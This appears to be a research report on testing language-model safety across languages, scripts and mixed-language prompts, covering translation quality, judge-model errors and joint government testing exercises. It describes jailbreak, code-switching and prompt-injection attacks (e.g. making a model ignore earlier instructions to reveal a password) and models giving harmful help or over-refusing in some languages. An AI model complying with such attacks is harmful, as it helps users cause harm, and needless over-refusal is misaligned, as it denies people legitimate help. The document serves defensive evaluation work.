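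Some types of request showed larger changes than those averages. ALLaM's overall rate was only 0.9 points higher in Moroccan Arabic than in standard Arabic, but its rate on intellectual-property requests rose from 22.9 to 40.4 percent. In *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) used natively written prompts instead and found much lower rates, from 0.2 to 4.6 percent across seven models. Their automatic grader agreed with a human on only 77.7 percent of a sample, and they think the true rates are higher.

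Most lists would count Singlish, a Singaporean creole, under English. *Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) tested SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 adapted for Southeast Asian languages, on prompts built from posts on Singaporean online forums. A detector made for Singlish classed 50.5 percent of the model's answers to 12,500 unsafe prompts as toxic. After the researchers trained the model on 25,000 examples, the figure was 8.7 percent. Refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 9.3 to 99.6 percent, while refusals of 12,500 safe prompts rose only from 0.2 to 1.0 percent.

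Toxicity fell from 50.5 to 8.7 percent, a reduction of 83 percent. The paper's abstract puts the reduction at 99 percent, a figure that seems to come from the refusal rate, and the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* repeats it. The study is better used as evidence that training on a local variety works. It is not evidence that English safety training fails in Singlish, because SEA-Lion had no explicit safety training at the start.

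The script people type in also matters. Hundreds of millions of Indians type their languages in Latin letters, but Sharma (2026), in *The Invisible Gap*, notes that benchmarks for generating text in Indian languages leave out this romanised form. *Script Gap* (2025) reports that 56 percent of messages at one Indian maternal-health organisation were romanised, and that models sorted patients' queries by urgency less reliably when the queries were romanised.

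*BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman et al., 2026) isolated the effect by presenting the same Bangla prompts in three forms. The mixed form replaced some of the Bangla words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones. The table gives the percentage of unsafe prompts that each system classed as safe.

| System | Bangla script | Mixed | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six language models (average) | 47.0 | 49.1 | 63.4 |
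| IndicGuard | 30.3 | 32.3 | 62.9 |
| PolyGuard | 32.7 | 35.2 | 60.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3 | 60.1 | 51.8 |

IndicGuard, a guard model for ten Indian languages, missed twice as many unsafe prompts in romanised Bangla as in Bangla script. The share of appropriate answers from the six language models tested also fell, from 78.3 percent in Bangla script to 68.0 percent in romanised form. Mixing languages made little difference, but the test mixed them by swapping words one by one, which does not reproduce how bilingual people talk.

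By contrast, *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages and found that romanised spelling lowered the jailbreak rate from 75.5 to 41.6 percent. But the tasks were harmless ones wrapped in jailbreak-style instructions, and the models had to answer in a fixed format that offered refusal as an option. The lower rate means that models complied less often with harmless tasks, which is weak evidence about harmful ones.

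Script can matter even when a language is usually written in only one. Akinode and colleagues found far more off-target answers in Amharic than in Hausa, although the two languages have similar amounts of digital text. They suspect the cause is Amharic's Ge'ez script, which language models break into many small pieces.

### Mixed languages

The best-known test of code-switching used extreme mixtures, with about eight languages in each prompt. In *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024) had GPT-4o blend the 315 English MultiJail prompts with their translations into nine languages. Switching from plain English to these mixtures raised the unsafe-response rate from 13.7 to 26.0 percent for GPT-4o, from 16.3 to 33.6 percent for Llama 3 8B and from 18.1 to 43.2 percent for Mistral 7B. Claude 3 Sonnet's rate rose only from 1.3 to 3.2 percent, perhaps because Anthropic had trained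 it on the original prompts, most of which came from an Anthropic dataset.

Hardly anyone mixes eight languages in one sentence, so a test that does this is a stress test more than a sample of ordinary use. In a further experiment on GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, Yoo and colleagues varied the number of languages. Mixtures of two also produced more unsafe answers than single languages did, and the rate rose as they added more languages.

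Newer models seem to handle everyday mixtures better. Akinode and colleagues wrote 343 harmful prompts about African settings and compared each African-language version with one that mixed in English. In all six models reported, the average unsafe-response rate was lower for the mixed prompts, by 0.9 to 7.9 percentage points, with the largest difference in Haiku 4.5. Off-target answers were also generally rarer, so the English words probably helped the models interpret the requests without making them more likely to comply. There were exceptions, such as DeepSeek 3.2 in Yoruba, where the unsafe-response rate rose from 15 to 20 percent.

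Filters in front of a model can miss prompts that mix languages. In *Going PLACES* (2026), a study of image generators, a filter passed 2.13 percent of human-written mixed prompts as safe but flagged their English translations. For a language like Bangla, the evidence so far favours adding romanised prompts to a test before mixed ones. However, people often romanise and mix at once, and the Bangla study did not cover that combination.

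### The cost of testing everything

Each of these distinctions multiplies the number of tests needed. Suppose an assessor wants to cover 20 languages, three written forms (native script, romanised and mixed), three input types (text, image and voice) and 16 categories of harm. That makes 2,880 combinations. At 100 prompts per combination, the assessor needs 288,000 answers for one version of one model. Even then, by the rule of three, a combination with no failures could have a true failure rate of up to about 3 percent.

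Some cells are redundant. Romanised and native-script text sound the same when read aloud, which removes 320 cells, and languages such as Swahili and Yoruba already use the Latin alphabet, so they don't need a separate romanised test. The grid is still very large without these cells.

Checking the answers would cost more than generating them. At the price Kanepajs and colleagues paid for text answers, generating 288,000 would cost around $1,600, although images and speech would cost more. Native speakers would need 4,800 hours to check them all at one minute per answer. Abdelnasser and colleagues used automatic graders and tested only typed Arabic, but they still needed 49,620 answers and 148,860 gradings per model, and they ran the full comparison on four of their seven models.

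### Thinning the grid

*Risk-weighted sampling* assigns more prompts to the cells where use or likely harm is greatest. It gives a good estimate of the harm that typical users face, but leaves rare languages almost untested. If an assessor can run 32,000 prompts and divides them by share of use, a language with 0.1 percent of the traffic gets 32, or two for each category of harm. The assessor can raise the weights of languages that attackers might exploit, but has to guess which those are, and earlier tests of other models are a poor guide.

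*Pairwise coverage*, a method from software testing, tests every combination of values for any two factors at least once, such as Bangla with self-harm or romanised text with images. *TestifAI* (2026) explains that the remaining factors can take any value. The method relies on research showing that one or two conditions were enough to trigger most software failures, which is summarised in *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST. *ASTRAL* (2025) applied this kind of method to safety tests of language models, combining harm categories with features such as writing style, and suggested adding language as a factor.

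In the example, the two largest factors have 20 and 16 values, so the smallest pairwise plan has 320 cells. That requires 32,000 answers, a ninth of the full grid. The plan pairs each language with each category of harm, but in only one written form and one input type. If a guard model fails only on self-harm requests in romanised Bangla, the plan may well miss the failure.

What the plan guarantees depends on how the assessor defines the factors, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out for tests that combine images and text. If the assessor treats each language in each written form as a separate variety, there are 60 varieties, and a pairwise plan needs 960 cells, or 96,000 answers. The plan then includes self-harm requests in romanised Bangla, but still in only one input type. Coverage also measures only what testers tried. *M³-Test* cites research on neural networks in which greater coverage did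 not always mean more defects found, and it judges a test set by the failures it exposes instead.

A *minimum floor* gives every language a small test. Fifty prompts in each of 200 languages would take 10,000 answers. Even a test this small can find large failures. If a model's true unsafe-response rate is 58 percent, as Haiku's appeared to be in Yoruba, the chance that it would answer all of just ten prompts safely is about one in 6,000. But a model with a true rate of 2 percent would get through a 50-prompt test without a failure more than a third of the time. With about three prompts for each category of harm, the test would also probably miss a problem like ALLaM's with intellectual property in Moroccan Arabic.

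The floor and the pairwise plan cover different gaps, and together they would take 42,000 answers, about 15 percent of the full grid. It makes sense to run the floor first, in the written forms people use, because the weakest language differs from model to model. Any language that does badly should then join the 20 in the larger test, however few speakers it has. For languages outside the floor, the assessor has no direct evidence and would have to rely on statistical inference.

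## Preparing test prompts and grading the answers in other languages

After choosing the languages for a test, assessors need prompts in each one and a way to grade the answers. Mistakes in the prompts or the grading change the measured unsafe-response rate, even though the model's behaviour stays the same.

### From machine translation to native writing

| Method | Cost | Comparison with English | What it misses |
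|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Lowest, software only | Direct, where the translation is right | Slang and idioms, and harms absent from the English source |
| Checked translation | A few hours of a native speaker's time per few hundred prompts | Direct, with fewer errors | Harms absent from the English source |
| Localisation | Higher, needs local knowledge | Partial, since names, laws and places differ | Harms that don't fit the English template |
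| Native writing | Highest, needs authors in every language | None without translating back | Whatever the authors did not think of |

Machine translation works far better in some languages than in others. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024) presents M-ALERT, a test set with 15,000 prompts in each of English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. The team ran the English prompts through three translation systems and used a scoring model to pick the best version. Human reviewers rated a sample of the translations 0.95 out of 1.

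Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) had difficulty translating prompts into Bengali and Malay for *LinguaSafe*, a test set of 45,000 entries in 12 languages. When a language model translated the prompts without further help, 71 percent of the sampled Bengali translations and 36 percent of the Malay ones contained errors. Automatic revision and human correction reduced these rates to 12 and 3 percent. The team wanted to adapt the prompts to local culture as well as translate them, so the 71 percent probably includes many translations that were readable but culturally unsuitable.

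*How I Aligned Your Model* points out that language models often refuse to translate the harmful requests in safety prompts. Some of the models that Friedrich and colleagues tried answered the requests instead of translating them.

Human checking removes many translation errors, but the translated prompts still cover only the harms in the source text. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that inspectors checked a random tenth of XSafety's corrected translations and passed more than 99 percent of them. Wang and colleagues had first removed sentences tied to Chinese culture so that the same test would work in every language. This makes XSafety results easy to compare across languages but leaves out harms specific to one language.

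Localised tests put some of those harms back. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) uses 25 types of harm specific to each country, based on its institutions, online platforms and laws. *BabelSafe* (2026) takes its rules from 17 regional sources of AI regulation and treats Canadian French separately from French.

*AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) collects 2,951 short prompts written natively in Albanian. The prompts are in the standard language, without the dialects and slang in which people often express harmful ideas. Google Translate produced the English versions, and nobody corrected them systematically. A tester who used them to compare Albanian with English would therefore have translation errors in the English prompts, whereas such errors are usually in the other language.

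A test can also take its subject matter from local people and still depend on machine translation. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) started from questions that 155 experts in six African countries had written for a Google project. The experts included health workers, teachers, religious leaders and lawyers. They had worked in seven languages, but *UbuntuGuard* uses only their English questions. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how an assistant should behave, and other models wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. Google Translate then translated the rules and conversations into 11 African languages.

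Abdullahi and colleagues used an automatic scorer to rate the translations, and one native speaker of each of four languages read 20 of them to help set the pass mark. They applied the same mark to the other languages, for which they had no native speakers. They dropped Tumbuka because it scored close to zero. Of 3,572 test items, 2,307 remained, but Igbo fell from 388 to 98 and Nyanja from 144 to 39. The remaining items are the ones that software translates well, so they may also be easier than average for a model to understand.

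### When the translation is wrong

A bad translation can raise or lower the measured rate of unsafe answers. If the harmful meaning is lost, the model answers a harmless question. A careful grader marks that answer as safe, which makes the model look safer than it is, but a grader that counts every answer except a refusal as unsafe can raise the rate. If the harmful meaning survives in odd wording, the prompt may be unlike anything in the model's safety training. The model may then help with a request it would have refused in normal phrasing, and so look less safe than it is for native speakers.

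Zhang and colleagues audited the translations in MultiJail, the 315-prompt test set from 2023. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali compared each translation with the English and rated it from 1 to 5. Of the 945 pairs, 40 were poor or unintelligible and another 66 had noticeable problems, 11 percent in total. The auditors had expected better because native speakers had supposedly done the translating.

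The Bengali translations turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car" and the word for illegal drugs into the word for medicine. A Chinese translation turned drugging someone's drink into secretly drinking it. Models answered the Bengali car prompt safely 43 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for the Chinese version, which was closer to the original. They may have answered the harmless question and been marked unsafe for it, or they may have guessed the real meaning and helped. In either case, the score wouldn't show how they treat a Bengali speaker who asks the real question.

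Yet translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the variation in the prompt-specific gap. This gap is how much harder a prompt is to refuse in a given language than a statistical model predicts from the prompt's difficulty in English and the language's general effect.

Both findings can be true because most of the translations were good and the gap varies a lot for other reasons. Suppose 4 percent of translations are bad, and a bad translation raises the gap by 0.5 on average. If everything else gives the gap a variance of 1, bad translations add only 0.04 × 0.96 × 0.5², or about 0.01. The 4 percent and the 0.5 are close to the real figures. In the audit, 4 percent of pairs got one of the two lowest ratings, and their average gap was 0.58, compared with 0.13 for pairs that got one of the two highest.

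A few errors were still very large. The car prompt had a gap of 8.2 in Bengali, and its translations accounted for 7 of the 15 largest gaps in the dataset. Because the large errors are few, MultiJail is still usable for comparing average rates between languages. A native speaker should read the translations before anyone draws a conclusion about one prompt or a category with only a few prompts.

One person could do that check by reading all 315 pairs in under five and a half hours, at a minute per pair. Automatic quality scores are a weak substitute, since their correlation with native speakers' ratings averaged 0.29 in Bengali, 0.24 in Thai and 0.09 in Chinese. No native speakers rated the translations in the other six languages, including Swahili and Javanese.

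An accurate translation can still fail to carry a prompt's meaning into another culture. Native speakers reviewed 30 prompts with top translation ratings and extreme gaps, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some mentioned American institutions such as the FBI, and others sounded less threatening in the target culture. A translation check would also miss faults in the English source. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 original prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, and native speakers pointed out one that asks how to prevent credit card fraud.

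Large differences between languages also appear in M-ALERT, which has much better translations. Llama 3 gave safe answers to all the English prompts about tax crime but to only 68 percent of the Italian ones. Llama 3.1 gave safe answers to 55 percent of the propaganda prompts in English and 97 percent in German. Friedrich and colleagues reviewed examples by hand and attributed the differences to the models. But in their published propaganda example, the English prompt asks for a "fake news article", while the German one asks for a forged article, without the word "news". If the software translated that phrase the same way throughout the category, some of the difference may come from the wording.

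M-ALERT also shows that overall scores can hide inconsistent verdicts on individual prompts. Alibaba's QwQ-32B gave safe answers at least 97 percent of the time in each of five languages, but it got the same verdict in all five for only 89 percent of prompts. The models' answers were sampled with some randomness, so some verdicts would also have changed in a second English run.

### What localised prompts add

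A localised prompt may get a different result because of its local content or because its wording changed. To separate these effects, *How I Aligned Your Model*, published in October 2026, used templates based on 200 HarmBench requests. It filled the same translated template with either generic harmful terms or real local groups, institutions and events.

Localised prompts lowered the average unsafe-response rate for five of seven models on the HarmBench requests. The rate fell from 4.2 to 2.5 percent for Google's Gemma 4 31B and from 13.0 to 6.0 percent for the 70-billion-parameter version of the Swiss model Apertus. It rose from 10.1 to 12.2 percent for the smaller Apertus. A developer who saw only these averages might decide that localisation was not worth the money.

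However, the two kinds of prompt exposed different failures. When the researchers kept the wording fixed, models failed about equally often on translated and localised prompts, but fewer than half of the requests that made a model fail did so in both forms. About 45 percent of the failures that only one form exposed came from the localised prompts. By these figures, testing with translated prompts alone would have missed roughly a quarter of the requests that could make a model fail.

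Culture may not explain all of that quarter. The same study found that testing only one set of terms per template missed about half of the templates that could produce an unsafe answer, so a second set of generic terms would also have exposed new failures. One language model generated the local details and another checked them, so the prompts were limited to the information those models could provide about each place. In a small human evaluation covering 11 languages, safety experts rated the prompts 4.5 out of 5 for cultural fit. They agreed with 91 percent of the "harmful" labels but only 65 percent of the "harmless" ones, so the study may overstate over-refusal.

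An assessor who has the resources should use translated prompts to compare languages, and localised or natively written prompts to look for failures that the translations miss. Combining both in a single score makes it difficult to compare languages. LinguaSafe combines translated, localised and native material. On its combined vulnerability score, where higher is worse, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 5.9 in Thai and 28.3 in Hungarian. The native entries have no counterparts in other languages, so part of that gap may come from differences in the prompts. Ning and colleagues also used guard models to filter LinguaSafe's native material for harmful content, which may have removed harms that the guard models could not recognise.

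### How judge models go wrong

A judge model makes two kinds of error when it grades answers in a language it handles poorly. It may miss harm, for example because it doesn't recognise a slang word for a drug. It may also flag a harmless answer because it recognises an alarming word but not the meaning of the sentence around it. The first error lowers the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of unsafe answers it catches, and the second lowers its *specificity*, the share of safe answers it passes. Translating the answers into English first may help, but it adds the translator's errors to the judge's.

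Researchers often measure agreement between a judge and people with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If 95 percent of answers are safe, a judge that marks everything as safe agrees with people 95 percent of the time, but its kappa is zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found a similar effect in comparisons between judges, which seemed to agree mainly because they kept giving the same dominant label.

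Judges do fairly well when they only have to decide whether an answer is safe. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), a study of misinformation, found that judges matched human labels more than 85 percent of the time in most languages, but less often and less consistently in Igbo.

Judge models do worse on broader questions. A July 2026 review, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages*, describes research in which judges scored answers directly and agreed very little with people in Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. Good results on one task in Bengali therefore don't show that a judge can handle Bengali in general. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five judge models on five tasks in 25 languages. The judges' verdicts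 were inconsistent across languages, with an average kappa of about 0.3, and consistency was particularly poor in low-resource languages. Neither larger models nor multilingual training directly improved consistency.

An average across languages can hide poor grading in one of them. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with people more than 92 percent of the time on average across ten languages. The average would still be above 92 percent if agreement were 96 percent in nine languages and 60 percent in the tenth.

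Zhang and colleagues had two people each grade 30 answers per language, compared their grades with those of GPT-5.2, and published separate figures for each language. The average kappa was 0.96 in English, about 0.73 in Bengali and Chinese, and a perfect 1.0 in Arabic, Korean and Swahili. Kappa averaged 0.75 in the three languages where native speakers read the answers (Chinese, Thai and Bengali) and 0.91 in the six where graders relied on Google Translate. Graders who read a translation may agree more with GPT-5.2 because they cannot see what the translation lost, although with so few answers the difference could be chance.

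The choice of judge also affects the result. GPT-4o mini's measured unsafe-response rate rose from 6.6 to 9.7 percent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced GPT-5.2 as the judge.

Some studies use guard models as graders, including M-ALERT, which used Llama Guard 3. UbuntuGuard tested such models in African languages using the F1 score, which combines missed violations and false alarms into a figure out of 100. Llama Guard 3 scored 50 in English, partly because it applies its own fixed rules, and 38 when the rules and conversations were both in African languages. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-120B fell from 95 to 52. It scored 81 when the rules were in English and the conversations in African languages, and 11 of the 15 systems tested did better this way. Assessors should probably keep a grader's instructions in English, unless a test on their own languages favours translating them.

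### Answers that need their own labels

A grader with only two labels, "safe" and "unsafe", has to guess how to count unintelligible and off-topic answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers to harmful requests: 60 refusals, 5 harmful answers and 35 unintelligible or off-topic ones. If the grader counts the 35 as safe, the unsafe-response rate is 5 percent. The rate is 7.7 percent if the grader leaves them out and 40 percent if it counts them as unsafe. A separate "invalid" label lets readers see all the counts and choose the rate that fits the claim.

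Zhang and colleagues used a judge that scored answers from 1 to 5, or 0 if they were irrelevant, incoherent or missing. They left the zeros out of the analysis. Less than 1 percent of answers were invalid or missing. In a separate check of xAI's Grok models, about 4 percent of the answers in Javanese showed that the model had not understood the prompt. Excluding those answers and blocked requests raised the unsafe-response rate from 15.4 to 16.1 percent. The increase would be larger for a model that understood the language less well.

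An answer that opens with a warning and then gives the harmful help also needs its own label. On Zhang's scale, a refusal that still contains some useful harmful details scores 3, which counts as unsafe. A grader that looks mainly for refusal phrases could miss the harm. LinguaSafe may have this weakness because it uses keywords and a small model to detect refusals, then checks only the remaining answers for harm.

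### Correcting for the judge's errors

The formula that Chouldechova and colleagues give for the rate a grader reports also works in reverse. An assessor who knows a judge's sensitivity (TPR) and specificity (1 − FPR) can solve it for the true rate. The result is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way. The table applies it to a judge that flags 8 percent of answers.

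| Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 8% | 6.5% |
| 0.50 | 0.97 | 8% | 10.6% |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 8% | 4.0% |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 8% | −2.9% |

In the first row, 65 of every 1,000 answers are unsafe. The judge catches 52 of them and wrongly flags 28 safe ones, so it flags 80 in total. In the second row, 106 are unsafe. The judge catches 53 of them and wrongly flags 27 safe ones, so it again flags 80. If the first row described English and the second Yoruba, the uncorrected results would be identical even though the model was much less safe in Yoruba.

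Lowering the specificity from 0.97 to 0.95 cuts the corrected rate from 6.5 to 4.0 percent. At 0.90, the judge would be expected to wrongly flag about 10 percent of safe answers, which is more than it flagged in total, so the formula gives an impossible negative rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommendation software, based specificity on only three human labels for one dataset, and three of the four corrected rates for that dataset were below zero.

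The correction also breaks down when the judge is little better than guessing. Sensitivity plus specificity is then close to 1, so the correction's denominator is close to zero and small errors in either estimate change the result greatly, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge of customer transaction agents caught only about a fifth of the types of failure. By its rough calculation, if such a judge flagged 10 percent of cases, the true rate would be between 29 and 56 percent. If the judge flagged none, the assessor would learn almost nothing.

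### How much human labelling the correction needs

To estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity, people must label a sample of the kinds of answers it grades. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calls this sample a calibration dataset. It must contain enough unsafe answers to estimate sensitivity and enough safe ones to estimate specificity. The assessor needs a separate set for each language, because error rates measured in English don't show how accurately the judge grades answers in Yoruba.

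A simple random sample usually contains too few unsafe answers to estimate the judge's sensitivity precisely. If the true rate is 6.5 percent, 200 labelled answers will include about 13 unsafe ones. If the judge catches 10 of those, the 95 percent confidence interval for its sensitivity is 50 to 92 percent. If the judge flags 8 percent of all answers and its specificity is 97 percent, the corrected unsafe rate would be between about 6 and 11 percent, before allowing for error in the specificity.

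A more efficient plan is to label every answer that the judge flags and a random sample of the rest. Suppose the judge flags 80 of 1,000 answers, and native speakers agree that 52 of them are unsafe. They also read 200 of the 920 answers that it passed and find 3 unsafe ones. Scaled up to all 920, that is about 14 missed answers, which brings the total to about 66 unsafe answers, or 6.6 percent. The range is still about 5.7 to 9.2 percent, because the estimate of missed answers is based on only 3 cases. The plan takes 280 labels, or under five hours at a minute each. The assessor has to scale up the sample results, because treating the 280 answers as a random sample would greatly exaggerate both the unsafe-response rate and the judge's sensitivity.

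The final interval should include uncertainty from both the calibration set and the test. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, estimated its judge's sensitivity from 70 human labels and its specificity from 94. It then repeated the correction 10,000 times with randomly varied data and error rates to see how much the result changed.

The correction treats the human labels as the truth, so the labellers need to read the language well and understand the harm. They should also work without seeing the judge's verdict, which could bias them towards agreeing with it. In Zhang's study, one of the two labellers had a kappa of 0.90 with the judge in Chinese and the other only 0.56, so two people should label at least some of the answers.

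Reusing a calibration set for another model saves work, but it is valid only if the judge makes the same kinds of errors on both models' answers. The errors can differ when one model refuses in a single sentence and the other writes long answers with warnings. Labelling a few dozen of the new model's answers in each language would reveal a large change in the judge's error rates, but not a small one.

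## Multilingual testing run by governments

Few developers employ people who can read test answers in ten languages and recognise harm in each. Governments can divide that work, because each has native speakers of its own languages. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that test AI models. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has published three joint exercises, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found none after the third.

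In the first test, a pilot in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same school mathematics problems to Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. According to the network's report, *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the scores they measured differed by more than five points. The teams compared code and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answers differently. Fixing these differences raised the score in Singapore's test from 89.9 to 96.2 percent.

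The American institute also ran a knowledge test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but the worked examples in the prompts were all in English, which may have widened the gap. The pilot did not test safeguards.

### The joint exercise in ten languages

The second exercise, in February 2025, did test safeguards. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Singapore's institute led the work, which went as follows:

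1. The institutes chose two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B, and ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They wanted a range of high- and low-resource languages for which they had native speakers.
2. They took 699 English prompts from three existing test sets. Of these, 251 were jailbreaks, 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime.
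3. People and software translated the prompts, and native speakers checked the results.
4. Singapore adjusted the settings in trial runs, then ran every language on Moonshot, its open-source testing tool.
5. A third model, the judge, labelled each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and as a refusal or not.
6. Each institute's annotators labelled the answers in one to three languages. Where they disagreed with the judge, the human label counted.

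The report's total of "over 6,000" prompts would fit nine full translations, which would make 6,291. But the Cantonese test had only 148 prompts and the Farsi test 248, and neither included jailbreaks. The models did worst on jailbreaks, so overall scores in these two languages are not comparable with those in the others.

An acceptable answer is relevant and does not enable harm, so the acceptability rate is roughly 100 percent minus the unsafe-response rate. It averaged 85.1 percent for Model A and 73.7 percent for Model B, though the report does not disclose which model is which. Model A scored above 80 percent in every language and Model B above 60 percent, and all languages were within about 10 to 15 points of English.

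Vij and colleagues say that safeguards in other languages "lag slightly behind" English, but a slight gap can matter a great deal. If 90 percent of a model's answers are acceptable in English, a ten-point drop in another language doubles the share of unacceptable answers from 10 to 20 percent.

Protection against jailbreaks was weakest, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time. Japan ran the same test separately and found that 63.7 percent of attacks on one model succeeded in Japanese, compared with 26.3 percent in English. For the other model, the figures were 33 and 23 percent. Of the attacks tried in both Korean and English, 98 succeeded only in Korean and 29 only in English.

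Many of these attacks tried to make the model ignore earlier instructions and, for example, reveal a password. Singapore put the instructions and the attack in a single message, although products normally keep them separate. This may have made the attacks easier in every language, so the gaps between languages are more informative than the success rates.

An average can also hide a gap between languages. Overall acceptability in French was within about one point of English, but acceptability on jailbreaks was 8 to 10 points lower.

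Privacy was the exception, because English did worse. Its acceptability rate was about 8 points below that of the best other language for Model A and 14 points below for Model B. Choosing the best of nine languages exaggerates the difference, and 8 points is only about 12 prompts out of 148. There may still be a real effect, since English answers often opened with a warning and then gave the private information anyway. In one case, when a user asked for a named pupil's exam results, one model asked for more details in English, but both models refused the Telugu version.

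### Where the judge and the annotators disagreed

| Language | Judge and humans disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less |

The most common cause was an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. The judge often treated the warning as sufficient.

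These percentages are not error rates for detecting harm. The French institute reports that its annotators and the judge agreed on acceptability in 97 percent of cases, which doesn't fit a disagreement rate of 8.3 percent. They disagreed about whether an answer was a refusal in 8 percent of cases on two of the test sets, so the headline figures may include disagreements about refusals. Refusals are harder to recognise in some languages. In Farsi, the models often gave an explanation before declining, and the judge missed refusals that did not come at the start.

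Japan published the counts behind its figures for 400 answers from each model, so readers can calculate how much harm the judge missed.

| Japanese answers | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to humans | 81 | 30 |
| Of those, caught by the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Of those, missed by the judge | 40 | 19 |
| Acceptable to humans but flagged by the judge | 0 | 0 |
| **Unacceptable rate, judge alone** | **10.25%** | **2.75%** |
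| **Unacceptable rate, humans** | **20.25%** | **7.5%** |

For Model 2, the judge and the humans disagreed about acceptability in fewer than 5 percent of cases, but the judge missed 19 of the 30 unacceptable answers. Low disagreement in Malay or Swahili therefore does not guarantee that the judge worked well in those languages. An assessor would need human labels in each language to correct for such errors.

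The real agreement may be even lower, because the Japanese annotators could see the judge's verdicts as they worked. That may be why they never cleared an answer the judge had flagged.

The models also often answered in the wrong language. One replied entirely in English to half of the Cantonese prompts and more than 75 percent of the Telugu prompts. When a model did write in Telugu, the text was sometimes so garbled or irrelevant that the annotator could only mark it as harmless. The Telugu scores therefore partly measure English answers and nonsense, and give little idea of how a model fluent in Telugu would behave.

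### How law and culture change what counts as harm

Canada's institute tested Cantonese, translating the prompts into the Cantonese of Hong Kong but judging the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. This made some of the prompts invalid. One concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, which expired in Canada at the start of 2016. The poem is still protected in Britain, where its copyright lasts 20 years longer. Reproducing the whole text in response to the same prompt could therefore infringe copyright in Britain but be harmless in Canada.

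The same problem arises in English, which people use under dozens of legal systems. A test result for a language needs to specify a country, at least for harms that depend on law. The Canadian annotator also found that the judge did not consider regional context or recognise when sensitive information was deliberately public.

Annotators who shared the same guidelines still judged some similar answers differently. One model gave details that would help someone make a fake video of a public figure, along with a warning. The Cantonese annotator followed the guidelines and marked the answer acceptable, but thought the rule was questionable. Annotators in other languages marked some answers of this kind unacceptable. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80 percent of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, so up to a fifth may come from the annotators.

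Some harms were also specific to the translated version. When asked for secret defence information, the models refused in both English and Farsi, but the Farsi answer also recommended sharing such information over messaging apps popular with Farsi speakers, which the judge did not flag. In Malay, a request to "forge" handwriting was translated as a request to "copy" it, which sounds much more innocent.

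### Limits of the exercise

The published results come from a single run in each language. The institutes repeated some runs in English, Japanese and Mandarin to check that the results were consistent, but published no such check for the other seven languages.

Most languages had few annotators. One person graded all the Telugu answers and another graded all the Farsi ones. Four people reviewed the Korean answers. They sometimes disagreed sharply and occasionally changed their minds when they looked again. They recommended a scale with several levels instead of a yes-or-no label.

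Both models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The figures are useful as evidence about methods and common weaknesses, but not as estimates for a current model.

### AI agents in nine languages

The third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes both. The first part tested two agents on 156 tasks in English and in each of eight other languages: Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

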